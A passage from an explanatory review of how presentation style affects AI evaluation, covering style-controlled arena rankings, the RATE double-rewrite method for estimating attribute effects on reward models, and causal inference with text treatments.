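| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) |

Controlling for formatting lowered agreement with all seven benchmarks, but the interval for each change includes zero. The seven drops are weaker evidence of a pattern than they may seem, because the comparisons use the same votes and many of the same models and so are far from independent.

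Controlling for every feature lowered agreement with six of the benchmarks, usually by more. This would make sense if varied vocabulary is partly a sign of content, since an answer that covers more material needs a wider range of words. Again, all the intervals include zero.

By contrast, controlling for formatting raised the correlation with each of four LMArena rankings, by between 0.008 and 0.072, though the intervals around these increases also include zero. As with AlpacaEval, closer agreement with human votes doesn't show that those votes are right.

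The 38 models matched to the Epoch index also do not include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose ranks changed most on the public leaderboard, so the comparison cannot show whether their new positions are more accurate.

A second outside test found that style control made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then collected blind votes on the assistants. Progress on benchmarks correlated with the human ratings at 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. Ten models are too few to detect a small difference, but a large improvement would probably have been visible.

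### Why better agreement would not settle the dispute

The lower correlations with capability benchmarks do not show whether formatting is a bias, and higher ones would not have either, because these benchmarks do not measure clarity.

Removing a pure formatting bias from a ranking can lower its agreement with a capability benchmark. Suppose that a model's true helpfulness is the sum of its capability and its clarity, which vary equally and independently. A ranking by true helpfulness would correlate with capability at 0.71. Now suppose that voters also reward useless formatting, and that models format in proportion to their capability, so that each model's bonus is 0.2 times its capability. The bonus would raise the correlation to 0.77, so removing it would lower the correlation even though the ranking would better reflect true helpfulness.

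The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose instead that there is no bonus and that formatting makes answers clear. Controlling for formatting would remove clarity from the ranking and leave only capability, so the correlation with the benchmark would rise to 1. That increase would look like evidence for the adjustment, even though the adjustment had removed half of what made the models helpful.

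These cases are hard to tell apart in real data. On compar:IA, a model's average use of bold, lists and headers correlated at 0.60 with its raw rating. Better models may format more because they organise their answers better, or models that format heavily may get higher ratings because voters like formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that changes presentation while keeping content fixed could separate the two explanations.

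One of Huang and colleagues' models shows how much a benchmark can miss. This assistant, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained, at first gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens and had the lowest human rating of the ten, even after style control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then received the votes and had three more days to improve it. The median length grew to 508 tokens, and the style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below a reference model from NVIDIA to 35 below.

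The style adjustment should already have accounted for the difference in length, so either the longer answers were better in ways the style features don't capture, or the adjustment did not fully account for such extreme brevity. Across the ten assistants, changes in human ratings were unrelated to changes in benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that voters preferred complete and detailed answers, while most benchmarks test one skill in a fixed format.

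### Whether formatting helps readers

Education research provides some evidence that layout can help people understand a text. Researchers call headings, emphasis and pointers "signals" because they draw attention to what matters without necessarily adding information. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues that covered 103 studies and 12,201 participants. On average, signals helped people remember material and apply it to new problems. They also reduced the mental effort people reported and directed their eyes to the relevant parts.

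If Markdown works the same way, some of the votes it wins are for a real benefit. In the fever example, the heading over the caveat would be a signal.

Zilinskas and colleagues use this idea to interpret their finding that bold text was less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. With all the features in the regression, one standard deviation more bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user voted after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. The figures for varied vocabulary were 16.2% and 13.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that visual signals are most useful when a voter has little other evidence. Later in a conversation, the voter has also seen how each model responds to corrections and uses earlier messages.

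The same pattern would appear if bold text biased voters. Voters may let appearance decide when they have read one answer quickly, and they have less need to once they have seen more of both models. Users also choose whether to continue, so those who ask a second question may have had different tasks or read more carefully from the start.

The analogy with education has limits too. The studies that Schneider and colleagues reviewed measured what people learned from teaching materials, whereas an arena records which answer people liked. A reader could enjoy a page of bold text and remember none of it. The meta-analysis also doesn't predict that signals should matter less as a conversation goes on. Schneider and colleagues tested a loosely similar idea, that signals help people less when they already know the subject, and did not find such an effect. Signals should also help only if they point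 to the right things, and bolding every third phrase gives the reader little guidance.

Zilinskas and colleagues propose testing this directly by randomly adding or removing formatting while keeping the content fixed. If signalling explains the pattern, these changes should affect votes more after one question than after several. The experiment could also record how long people spend on each part of an answer, to see whether the formatting guides their attention. A change in votes alone would fit the bias explanation equally well.

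### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, because their data can't show which is better. A large gap between a model's two positions means that its rank depends heavily on how readers value presentation, but it doesn't show which position is right.

The two rankings can also serve different readers. In the second round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, the style-controlled ratings put NVIDIA's reference model level with the assistant that GPT-6 Astra had trained. But in 65 direct contests, people chose NVIDIA's model 39 times and the other 18 times. The contests reflect the total effect, which suits people who will use an assistant without changing it. The controlled ratings suit developers who plan to change its style.

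A website that publishes both raw and style-controlled rankings still has to choose which to show first, and many visitors will look no further. Each company can also advertise whichever rank is more flattering. Still, a reader who sees that a model ranks 2nd in one table and 28th in the other will know to ask why.

Zilinskas and colleagues also want arenas to state what an adjustment removes, and to describe it as a design choice rather than a way to recover the one correct ranking. An arena that adjusts for length and Markdown would then need to say that it may also be removing some credit for completeness. They recommend fixing the list of features in advance, so that an arena can't try several adjustments and keep the one whose ranking it likes best.

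The adjustment for style can change even when the list of features stays the same, though. Huang and colleagues estimated coefficients for the same four style features in two rounds of voting less than two weeks apart. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero, while the one for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39. Much of this change may be noise, as the uncertainty intervals are wide. But both rankings would have been labeled "style-controlled", so an arena should publish the coefficients along with the ranks.

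### Choosing what to measure

The same issue arises outside chatbot rankings. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how well three kinds of model predict 42 kinds of real-world choices, such as which papers a conference accepts and which stories Reddit users upvote. The first uses only features a program can check, the second adds written criteria a language model can apply, and the third learns directly from the texts and people's choices. The third usually did best, which suggests that people reward qualities that are hard to put into words.

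Clarity may be one of the qualities readers value. Two people examined texts that scored high with the fully trained models but not on the written criteria, and noted clear writing in about a third of them. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, automated checks of correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted. Written criteria that included a brief and clear argument predicted this better. The checks may have been crude, but a ranking that agreed perfectly with them would still miss much of what these readers valued.

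To make the comparison fair, Spangher and colleagues had to remove features that predict a choice without reflecting the quality of the work. They looked for these features with several statistical tests and by asking a language model whether each one measured a text's circumstances, such as how it was selected, instead of its quality. For Reddit stories, removing about 70 of them reduced the fully trained model's predictive power above chance by roughly a sixth. How much of that was bias depends on whether the features had nothing to do with quality, and we can't tell that from the tests without some prior view of what quality is.

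Spangher and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that controlling for length, topic or genre changes what is measured. After they divide stories by length, their model predicts which of two stories of similar length readers prefer. That would be useful to the judge of a competition with a word limit, but a magazine editor with pages to fill might care more about which story readers prefer as written, even if it wins because the author took the space to develop the characters.

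## Estimating the effect of one attribute by rewriting twice

Leaderboard regressions can only use the answers that models already wrote. The main alternative is to have a language model rewrite answers with one attribute changed. This isolates that attribute's effect only if everything else stays the same, which rarely happens. A model that lengthens an answer will often correct its spelling and tidy its layout too, and those changes may also affect the score.

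Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose a correction in *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). They have the model rewrite its own rewrite, reversing the requested change, and then compare the two rewrites. Both have the corrected spelling, so fixing the spelling doesn't affect the comparison. They designed the method to find out what reward models reward, but it also applies to LLM judges.

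### The effect of an attribute on reward

The treatment here is an attribute of the answer, as it was for the editor who changes an answer's length. Let W be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Length has no natural yes or no, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off. R(a) is the reward that the model gives to answer a, and a(1) and a(0) are two versions of one answer that are identical except for the attribute. The average treatment effect (ATE) is

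ATE = E[R(a(1)) − R(a(0))]

The average can also cover only answers that already have the attribute, or only those that lack it. These are the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU):

ATT = E[R(a(1)) − R(a(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[R(a(1)) − R(a(0)) | W = 0]

The ATT is the average reward that answers with headings would lose without them. The ATU is the average reward that answers without headings would gain from having them. If p is the share of answers that have headings, then ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU.

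The ATT and ATU need not be equal. Suppose that 20% of answers have headings. These are mostly long answers with several parts, and removing the headings would lower their reward by 0.5. The other 80% are mostly single paragraphs, and adding headings would make them look silly and lower their reward by 0.1. The ATT is then 0.5, the ATU is −0.1, and the ATE is 0.02. Someone who saw only the ATE would conclude that headings barely affect the reward.

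A reward model scores each answer on its own, so the difference in reward between two versions is the same whichever came first. The ATT and the ATU can therefore differ only because the two groups contain different answers. Reber and colleagues add that reward models' preferences might be asymmetric, as human preferences often are, but this can't explain a difference between the two effects.

Which one matters depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to tell an assistant to use more headings needs the ATU, because the instruction will mostly affect answers without headings. Someone asking how much an assistant's existing headings contribute to its score needs the ATT.

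### Why comparing average rewards fails

The obvious shortcut is to skip the rewriting, label a set of answers and subtract one average from the other:

naive estimate = average R when W = 1 − average R when W = 0

This is a correlation, so confounders distort it, as the caveat distorted the comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which very negative texts also tend to have more typos and sloppier formatting. Suppose that sentiment has no effect on a reward model's scores, but typos lower them by 2 points, and that 60% of negative texts and 10% of positive ones have typos. Typos then lower the average score by 1.2 points for negative texts and 0.2 points for positive ones. The naive estimate of the effect of positive sentiment is therefore 1 point, when the true effect is zero.

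An analyst who knew about the typos could adjust for them in a regression, but would then have to do the same for formatting, vocabulary and everything else that might differ. Rewriting makes such a list unnecessary, because any attribute the rewriter leaves alone, such as topic or language, is the same in both versions even if the analyst never thought of it.

### What a single rewrite measures

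Let Re(a, w) be a rewrite of answer a in which the attribute has the value w. With one rewrite per answer, the estimated effect is

R(a) − R(Re(a, 0)) if the original has the attribute

R(Re(a, 1)) − R(a) if it does not

If the rewriter changed only the attribute, averaging these differences would correctly estimate the attribute's effect. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, which followed instructions about the target attribute fairly well but also made other changes. For instance, it nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute it was supposed to change.

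The resulting error depends on which version is the original. Suppose the attribute adds 1 point to an answer's score and GPT-4o's general tidying adds 2 points to any answer. If the original lacks the attribute, the rewrite gains both, so the estimate is 1 + 2 = 3. If the original has it, the rewrite loses the attribute but gains the tidying, so the estimate is 1 − 2 = −1. With a single rewrite, the attribute would therefore appear to raise the score in one group of answers and lower it in the other.

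If the two groups were equally large and their originals equally untidy, the errors would cancel and the ATE would be 1. But we can't assume the originals are equally untidy when the attribute is correlated with other things. If only the answers with the attribute need tidying, the estimates are 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the ATE is zero.

Reading a few rewrites works well for checking whether the target attribute changed, but less well for catching small changes elsewhere. Reber and colleagues suggest a numerical check: rewriting answers and then rewriting them back should restore the original distribution of rewards. When they tried this with sentiment on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with AI assistants, the rewards shifted, so GPT-4o must have changed something besides sentiment that affected the rewards.

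### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

Nobody can measure the off-target error in a single answer, because that would require the perfect counterfactual version that the rewrite was meant to approximate. But if the same kind of error is present on both sides of a subtraction, there is no need to measure it. The procedure is:

1. Label each answer according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model rewrite each answer so that the attribute takes the opposite value.
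3. Have it rewrite the result so that the attribute returns to its original value.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the reward of the version without the attribute from the reward of the version with it.
5. Average the differences over answers that originally had the attribute to estimate the ATT, and over those that lacked it to estimate the ATU. Weight the two by the number of answers in each group to estimate the ATE.

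In symbols, the difference for each answer is

R(Re(Re(a, 0), 1)) − R(Re(a, 0)) if the original has the attribute

R(Re(a, 1)) − R(Re(Re(a, 1), 0)) if it does not

Neither line includes the original answer's reward. The original supplies the content and the label, but GPT-4o wrote all the texts whose rewards are compared.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer with the target attribute also has typos, and its reward is −7.6. GPT-4o removes the attribute and corrects the typos, and the reward rises to −5.6. GPT-4o then restores the attribute without the typos, and the reward stays at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, but this difference comes from the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

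### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are unbiased under two assumptions. They divide an answer's features into the target attribute W, features Z that the rewriter never alters, such as the topic, and features e that it may alter, such as spelling.

The first assumption is that each rewrite draws new values of the altered features e from the same fixed distribution, whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. For example, GPT-4o may fix typos in only some answers, but it must fix them as often when making a text positive as when making it negative.

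The second assumption is that the reward is a sum of two parts,

R = f(W, Z) + g(e)

so that a typo costs the same with or without the attribute. For an answer that originally had the attribute, let e_1 be the altered features after one rewrite and e_2 those after two. The difference that RATE computes is

f(1, Z) + g(e_2) − f(0, Z) − g(e_1)

Because e_1 and e_2 come from the same distribution, g(e_1) and g(e_2) have the same average. They cancel in expectation, leaving f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), the effect of the attribute on that answer. The same argument works for answers without the attribute, with the order reversed. The errors may not cancel in any single answer, but the remaining noise averages out as the sample grows, and quadrupling the number of answers halves the error in the estimate.

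The first assumption is stricter than the typo example suggests, because it also requires that the second rewrite does no tidying beyond what the first one did. Typos meet this requirement because once GPT-4o has corrected them, there are none left to correct. But suppose each rewrite polishes the prose a little more and adds another 0.5 to the reward. Polish then adds 1 to the reward of the second rewrite and only 0.5 to that of the first, so RATE overstates the ATT by 0.5 and understates the ATU by 0.5. An analyst could test for this by rewriting a third time. The third rewrite has the same value of the attribute as the first, so it should receive the same reward on average if the assumption holds.

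If the second assumption fails, the estimate is still meaningful, but it describes a slightly different effect. Suppose headings help a rambling forum post much more than they help clean prose. RATE compares GPT-4o's prose with and without headings, so it will estimate the smaller effect. This resembles a controlled direct effect, with the other features held at whatever GPT-4o normally produces. It may be the more useful number for scoring chatbots, whose answers already read like GPT-4o's, but it could be misleading for text that people wrote.

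Reber and colleagues call the two assumptions sufficient conditions and don't claim that either holds exactly. They say the theorem is meant only to show that imperfect rewrites give correct causal estimates in some situations. Experiments would have to test whether real rewrites come close enough to meeting the assumptions.

### Tests with a known answer

Checking an estimator requires a case where the true effect is known. Reber and colleagues made one from IMDB film reviews. The attribute they chose was whether a review begins with a vowel, which should not affect the score from any sensible reward model. They arranged the data so that beginning with a vowel was correlated with having typos. If a method reports a large effect of vowels, it must therefore be measuring the effect of the typos.

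The naive and single-rewrite estimates were highly sensitive to such correlations, while RATE's were not. The paper prints ten randomly chosen reviews from the vowel experiment with their rewards. Three of the originals begin with a vowel. The last two columns are calculated from those rewards.

| Original review begins | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
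|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" | 0.064 | 0.096 | 0.095 | −0.032 | −0.001 |
| "Up until the last 20 minutes, I aws thinking" | 0.079 | 0.109 | 0.110 | −0.030 | 0.001 |
| "In the tilte I write" | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

GPT-4o changed "Imagine" to "Picture" in the first review, as instructed. In the other two, it changed "Up until" to "Until" and corrected "tilte" to "title", but both reviews still began with a vowel. The apparent effect of −0.030 in the second row therefore cannot be due to vowels.

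These failures didn't bias the estimate because the true effect was zero. If an attribute does affect the score, a rewriter that often leaves it unchanged would pull RATE's estimate toward zero, and rewriting twice doesn't correct for that.

In another test, the "reward model" was a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model. Its reward is the probability it assigns to a film review being positive. Reber and colleagues assume that length has almost no effect on this reward, since the classifier is very accurate. They then built eleven datasets, raising the share of long reviews that were positive from half in the first to all in the last. Each dataset had about 9,000 reviews (the paper gives 9,374, but the counts in its table add up to about 9,150).

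Suppose the classifier is perfect and gives 1 to positive reviews and 0 to negative ones. If a share c of long reviews and 1 − c of short ones are positive, the naive estimate of length's effect is the difference in average reward, c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1. This is 0 when c is 50%, 0.5 at 75%, and 1 at 100%, so in the last dataset length seems to determine the reward entirely. In the experiment, the naive estimate did grow large as the correlation increased, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

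The last dataset contains no short positive reviews and no long negative ones, so the positivity assumption fails completely. Regression can only fill this gap by assuming a curve, but RATE can use short positive reviews written by GPT-4o. Its estimate then depends on the quality of the rewrites, which people can at least read.

Reber and colleagues repeated the exercise with a real reward model, ArmoRM, on 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of AI answers rated for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. As they made helpfulness and complexity more correlated, RATE's estimate stayed about the same, while the naive estimate changed a great deal. This is weaker evidence than the other two tests because nobody knows the true effect for ArmoRM, and a method with a constant error would be just as stable.

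### Length and complexity in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three open reward models that ranked near the top of the RewardBench benchmark. The texts came from IMDB, HelpSteer and ELI5, which contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Reward models use very different scales, so the researchers divided each effect by a standard deviation to make the effects comparable.

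The Korean company NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several biases reported in FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. One of these was a preference for long answers. The naive estimate showed a strong length bias in FsfairX, but RATE found a considerably smaller one, which suggests that part of the apparent bias came from other differences between the long and short answers in the evaluation data. NCSOFT's model did remove the remaining length bias, but the improvement was smaller than the naive estimates implied because FsfairX had less of it to begin with.

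NCSOFT's model also gave lower rewards to more complex answers, which Reber and colleagues describe as a side effect of the correction. ArmoRM, the third model, had little length bias and didn't penalize complexity, so the penalty is evidently avoidable. The comparison doesn't prove that correcting for length caused the penalty, because NCSOFT targeted several biases at once. Still, a developer who had checked only length would have missed it.

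The number of rewrites also matters in real data. On ELI5, estimates of the effect of length from one rewrite were very different from those from two, for the ATE, ATT and ATU. In one printed example, a forum post about video games, written without capital letters, received a reward of 0.117 from ArmoRM. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and its shortened rewrite of that version scored 0.147. Comparing the longer version with the original post suggests that length adds 0.038, but comparing it with the second rewrite gives only 0.007, so most of the original gain must have come from GPT-4o's cleaner writing.

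The paper prints eight such ELI5 answers, four originally short and four originally long. Averaging their rewards gives:

| | Effect of length from one rewrite | Effect of length from two |
|---|---|---|
| Originally short answers | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Originally long answers | 0.009 | 0.000 |

Eight answers are far too few to estimate ArmoRM's length bias, but they give an idea of how large the correction can be. On these answers, the correction removes almost nine-tenths of the apparent effect.

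This result doesn't show that length biases in reward models are mostly spurious. It covers particular models and datasets, and the ELI5 posts are less tidy than most chatbot answers, so a rewriter has more to improve. The result also depends on RATE's assumptions, and the first is especially doubtful when a text is lengthened, because the rewriter will usually add information to fill the space.

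### Where the rewrites go wrong

The instruction to the rewriter defines the attribute. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" is vaguer than "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification", and that the two instructions will produce different rewrites and so measure different effects. They wrote an instruction, read the rewrites, and revised the instruction until the rewrites looked right. Each step requires human judgment, so two teams could reasonably measure different things under the name "helpfulness".

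Some attributes make no sense for some texts. When GPT-4o was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, it changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size". In another answer, it called bouillabaisse a "disappointing example" of a seafood soup, and ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.102 to 0.051. RATE would count this drop as an effect of sentiment, but the user had presumably asked for a good example of a soup, and the rewritten answer no longer gives one.

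GPT-4o also tended to answer texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them, so Reber and colleagues had to tell it explicitly not to. Models trained for safety tended not to make answers less helpful when asked. The rewriter also never saw the prompt. Reber and colleagues say this may not matter for length or sentiment but could matter for helpfulness, because judging whether an answer helps requires knowing what the user asked.

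The printed HelpSteer examples support this. One of the seven original answers labelled helpful summarises the treatment options for anxiety and has a reward of 0.164. Told to make it unhelpful, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. Told to make that helpful again, without access to the original details, it asked what the user needed to know about pills, which scored 0.040. The estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.117 from the single rewrite and −0.007 from the double rewrite, which is clearly the worse estimate.

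Averaged over all seven helpful answers, the estimated effect is 0.038 with one rewrite and almost exactly zero with two. A leading reward model probably gives higher scores to more helpful answers, so it is more likely that the first rewrite destroyed information that the second couldn't recover. In one case GPT-4o changed nothing, and all three versions scored 0.154. The sample is tiny, and rewriting twice may work better for other attributes, but an analyst who uses the method should read the second rewrites as carefully as the first.

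Cost is less of an obstacle, since Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 IMDB reviews twice with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They suggest extending the method to attributes with more than two values and to rewriting the prompt instead of the answer.

### Other ways to handle imperfect rewrites

Not all later researchers use the second rewrite. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model relies on surface features by producing versions of the preferred answer in a pair with neutral formatting, length and tone. It then records how much the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers changes. Since the rejected answer stays the same, the change in the gap is just the difference in reward between the original preferred answer and its rewrite, so any off-target change counts as sensitivity to style. *DynaCF* also takes the absolute value of each difference, which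 prevents upward and downward errors from cancelling. In the typo example, it would measure a change of 2.0 for an attribute that had no effect.

Another option is to make each rewrite more precise. *RewardExplainer* (2026) checks whether an attribute applies to an answer, finds the passage where it appears, and then has a model edit the answer using that passage as a guide. It compares these edits with rewrites from a plain instruction and with random changes on 50 pairs of answers. Two LLM judges mark each edit from 1 to 10 for changing the target attribute and preserving the rest, but one of them, GPT-5-mini, also writes the edits. A more basic concern is that a judge may give a high mark to an edit that also fixes two typos, while those fixes affect the reward model's score. Careful editing can be combined with rewriting twice, and smaller edits would leave fewer errors to cancel.

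*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate LLM judges, instead bounds the error that imperfect rewrites can cause. It uses the rewrites to estimate the directions in which judges' scores move when only an irrelevant attribute changes. It shows that the error in those directions is at most 2ρ/λ, where λ is the strength of the intended changes and ρ combines judge noise, accidental changes to content and other unintended edits. If ρ is a tenth of λ, the error is at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewrites can therefore be imperfect as long as the errors are small relative to the intended effect, which is harder to achieve when the attribute's true effect is small, as it was for vowels.

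### Rewriting twice with human judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's procedure outside the original paper, in their experiment on exaggerated features. They had a model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration. Four reward models and three LLM judges compared the two rewrites, and people judged the same pairs.

Unlike Reber and colleagues, Bharadwaj and colleagues used only originals without the exaggerated feature, so their results correspond to the ATU. They also mainly report how often a model preferred the exaggerated version, whereas RATE averages the differences in reward. A win rate doesn't show the size of an effect, since a model that added a tiny bonus for every list would prefer the list every time. Rewrite errors also don't cancel as well in a win rate. If a feature always adds 1 point and random differences between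 the rewrites add noise with a standard deviation of 2, the average difference is still 1, but the version with the feature wins only 69% of the time.

Subject to those caveats, models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often as the reward models did. Of the five features, reward models and people disagreed least about lists, on around 15% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. LLM judges preferred sycophantic answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people were evenly split.

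Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Here the simple comparison gives a smaller effect than the rewrites do, the opposite of the result for FsfairX and length. The two sets of figures come from different questions and different annotators, so they aren't strictly comparable. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people noticed the lists more when little else differed between the answers. It is also possible that in ordinary data, answers with lists are worse in other ways, which would hide some of the lists' appeal.

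Bharadwaj and colleagues classify the preference for lists as a bias, because models may favour lists even where prose would suit the question better. But on these pairs, human readers favoured lists about as strongly as the reward models did, so their votes don't justify correcting the models. To justify that, one would have to show that readers understood or remembered less from the lists they preferred.

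## When style and content cannot be changed separately

Rewriting an answer twice cancels changes that both rewrites share, but the meaning of "longer" remains ambiguous. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". Nobody could follow that instruction exactly, because extra words either add information or spread the existing information more thinly.

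In an example with invented scores, a reward model gives 8 to a 300-word answer that contains ten facts. GPT-4o shortens the answer to 100 words and drops three of the facts, and the score falls to 5. GPT-4o then lengthens the shortened answer, but it no longer has the missing facts, so it adds introductions and restatements, and the score rises only to 5.5.

| Version | Words | Facts | Words per fact | Invented score |
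|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| Shortened | 100 | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| Lengthened again | 300 | 7 | 43 | 5.5 |

The effect of length is 8 − 5 = 3 points with a single rewrite and 5.5 − 5 = 0.5 points with a double rewrite. The 3 points include the effect of losing facts, while the 0.5 measures the effect of filler. A developer who plans to ask an assistant for shorter answers can expect to lose about 3 points if the assistant cuts facts the way GPT-4o did. The 0.5 is the relevant estimate for whether an assistant can raise its score by padding.

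An answer's length is its number of facts multiplied by the average number of words per fact, so changing the length means changing at least one of those. Cutting a 300-word answer to 100 words while keeping all ten of its facts would make it three times as dense, and some readers would find that harder to follow.

RATE treats the lost facts the same way it treats corrected typos. Both rewrites contain seven facts, so the loss cancels out of the estimate. This suits an analyst who wants to exclude the effect of facts, but facts may be the main reason people like longer answers.

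GPT-4o may add facts when it lengthens a short answer, then keep them when it shortens the answer again. Both rewrites then contain the added facts, so comparing them leaves out the facts' effect on the preference score. If GPT-4o cuts the added facts instead, the comparison includes that effect. The estimate therefore depends on whether GPT-4o keeps the added facts in the second rewrite, which the instruction doesn't specify.

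### Facts in the printed rewrites

Reber and colleagues print examples in which changing a text's length also changes its content. One short ELI5 post lists "smaller form factors" among the advantages of solid-state drives. After GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened the post, it included an explanation that these drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 with one rewrite and 0.010 with two. The explanation that remained after shortening may account for part of the difference, though GPT-4o also tidied the post.

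A longer post, about leaving the website Digg, is more like the invented example. Shortening it lowered its reward by 0.024. Lengthening it again lowered the reward by another 0.003, and the new opening includes the remark that the move was "quite a journey". The paper prints only the first line or so of each version, which is too little to show which facts GPT-4o dropped.

The one length example printed in full explains why shaking one's limbs after a stretch feels good. GPT-4o expanded the 71-word original to 117 words by restating things, then cut it to 56 words without losing any facts. The 56-word version had the highest reward of the three, so at least for this answer, ArmoRM did not reward extra words that added no information.

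The clearest loss of content occurred when GPT-4o changed helpfulness rather than length. The first rewrite removed the names of five hit songs from the 2000s, and the second couldn't restore them, just as it couldn't restore what was lost from the answer about anxiety treatments. The estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.043 using one rewrite and 0.009 using two.

RATE may therefore find small length effects because of which facts its rewrites lose or keep, but these examples don't establish that. A direct test would count the facts in the original and both rewrites, much as Zhao and colleagues checked the statements in biographies. If the two rewrites differed in facts about as much as long and short answers normally do, this explanation would fail.

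### What the treatment is

Reber and colleagues cite Hernán's 2016 paper *Does water kill?* to support the point that some ambiguity in interventions is unavoidable. When the intervention changes length, this ambiguity can change the estimated effect considerably. Suppose that adding facts raises a score by 3, adding filler raises it by 0.5, and a rewriter told to lengthen answers adds facts 40% of the time and filler otherwise. The average effect of "longer" is then 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5. With the same reward model, a rewriter that adds facts only 20% of the time would produce an effect of 1.0.

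Social scientists faced a similar problem when they began to study how texts affect readers. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) reviews this work, including methods by Fong and Grimmer and by Egami and colleagues for finding latent treatments. A latent treatment is a feature, such as a topic, that nobody set directly and that a statistical model infers from the words.

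When a feature of a text cannot be changed separately from the rest, an analyst who attributes a difference in outcomes to it must assume that nothing else in the text both affects the outcome and varies with the feature. Randomly assigning documents to readers isn't enough, because each reader gets the whole document. If the long documents contain more facts, their readers also get more facts. An analyst who uses the data to find the feature should measure its effect in other documents, since a search through many features will turn up some that seem to matter only by chance.

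Adjusting for the rest of an answer's text is difficult because a record of the whole text also includes the feature being studied. Identical answers either all have headings or all lack them, so positivity appears to fail. In *Causal estimation for text data with (apparent) overlap violations* (2023), Gui and Veitch addressed this by modifying a language model's numerical representation of the text so that it keeps information about confounding but still allows the feature to vary.

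Adjusting for a representation of the text works only if the representation captures everything that affects both the feature and the outcome without revealing the feature itself. That is plausible for politeness, since a polite message and a rude one can contain the same request. It is less plausible for length, because an answer's full content reveals a lot about its length.

### Declaring some content off limits

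Wibisono and Wang first separate what someone can change from what must stay the same. In their example, an instructor wants a better course description to attract more students. She can change the description's tone but not the course's subject, such as from statistics to chemistry. The analyst therefore treats content as fixed and searches the remaining features for the one that most affects enrolment.

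The method scores each description on a feature such as formality, from just above 0 to just below 1. It then calculates expected enrolment twice, first with more formal descriptions made more common and then with less formal ones made more common, and subtracts the second result from the first. Suppose two descriptions have the same content and are equally common, with formality scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and enrolments of 40 and 50. Weighting them by formality gives 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 42, and weighting them by informality gives 48, so the estimated effect of formality is −6. This is smaller than the 10-student gap between the two descriptions because the method changes how common each one is instead of replacing one with the other.

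Wibisono and Wang need several assumptions. Each description must have a single well-defined outcome, with no hidden versions. The recorded background, such as the subject and the instructor, must include everything that affects both the description and enrolment. Courses with the same background and other features must include both higher and lower values of the feature being studied.

To search many features at once, they also use one shared record of the content. This requires that changing a feature does not also change other properties that the record omits. If it does, the method estimates the effect of what they call a "bundled policy", which changes several properties together. In the invented example, the 3 is the effect of changing words and facts together. An analyst who included facts in the record of content would be trying to estimate the 0.5.

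The user of the method has to decide what counts as content. Wibisono and Wang list whether a description is "terse or detailed" as style, but a detailed description may mention topics that a terse one leaves out. A user who counts those topics as content will estimate a different effect of detail from one who doesn't.

### The same research idea in different styles

A more direct approach is to keep the content the same, vary the style and have people check whether the content survived. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Style Wins, Substance Loses* with ideas from 600 machine-learning conference papers. They prepared 15 versions of each idea, using DeepSeek-V3 to write the variants. Nine, including the original, should have the same substance. These include a plain version, a verbose one, an overconfident one and one that presents the idea as part of a grand vision. The other six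 change the substance, for example by removing the support for an idea or introducing a logical flaw, and some use persuasive language to hide the change. LLM judges scored the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

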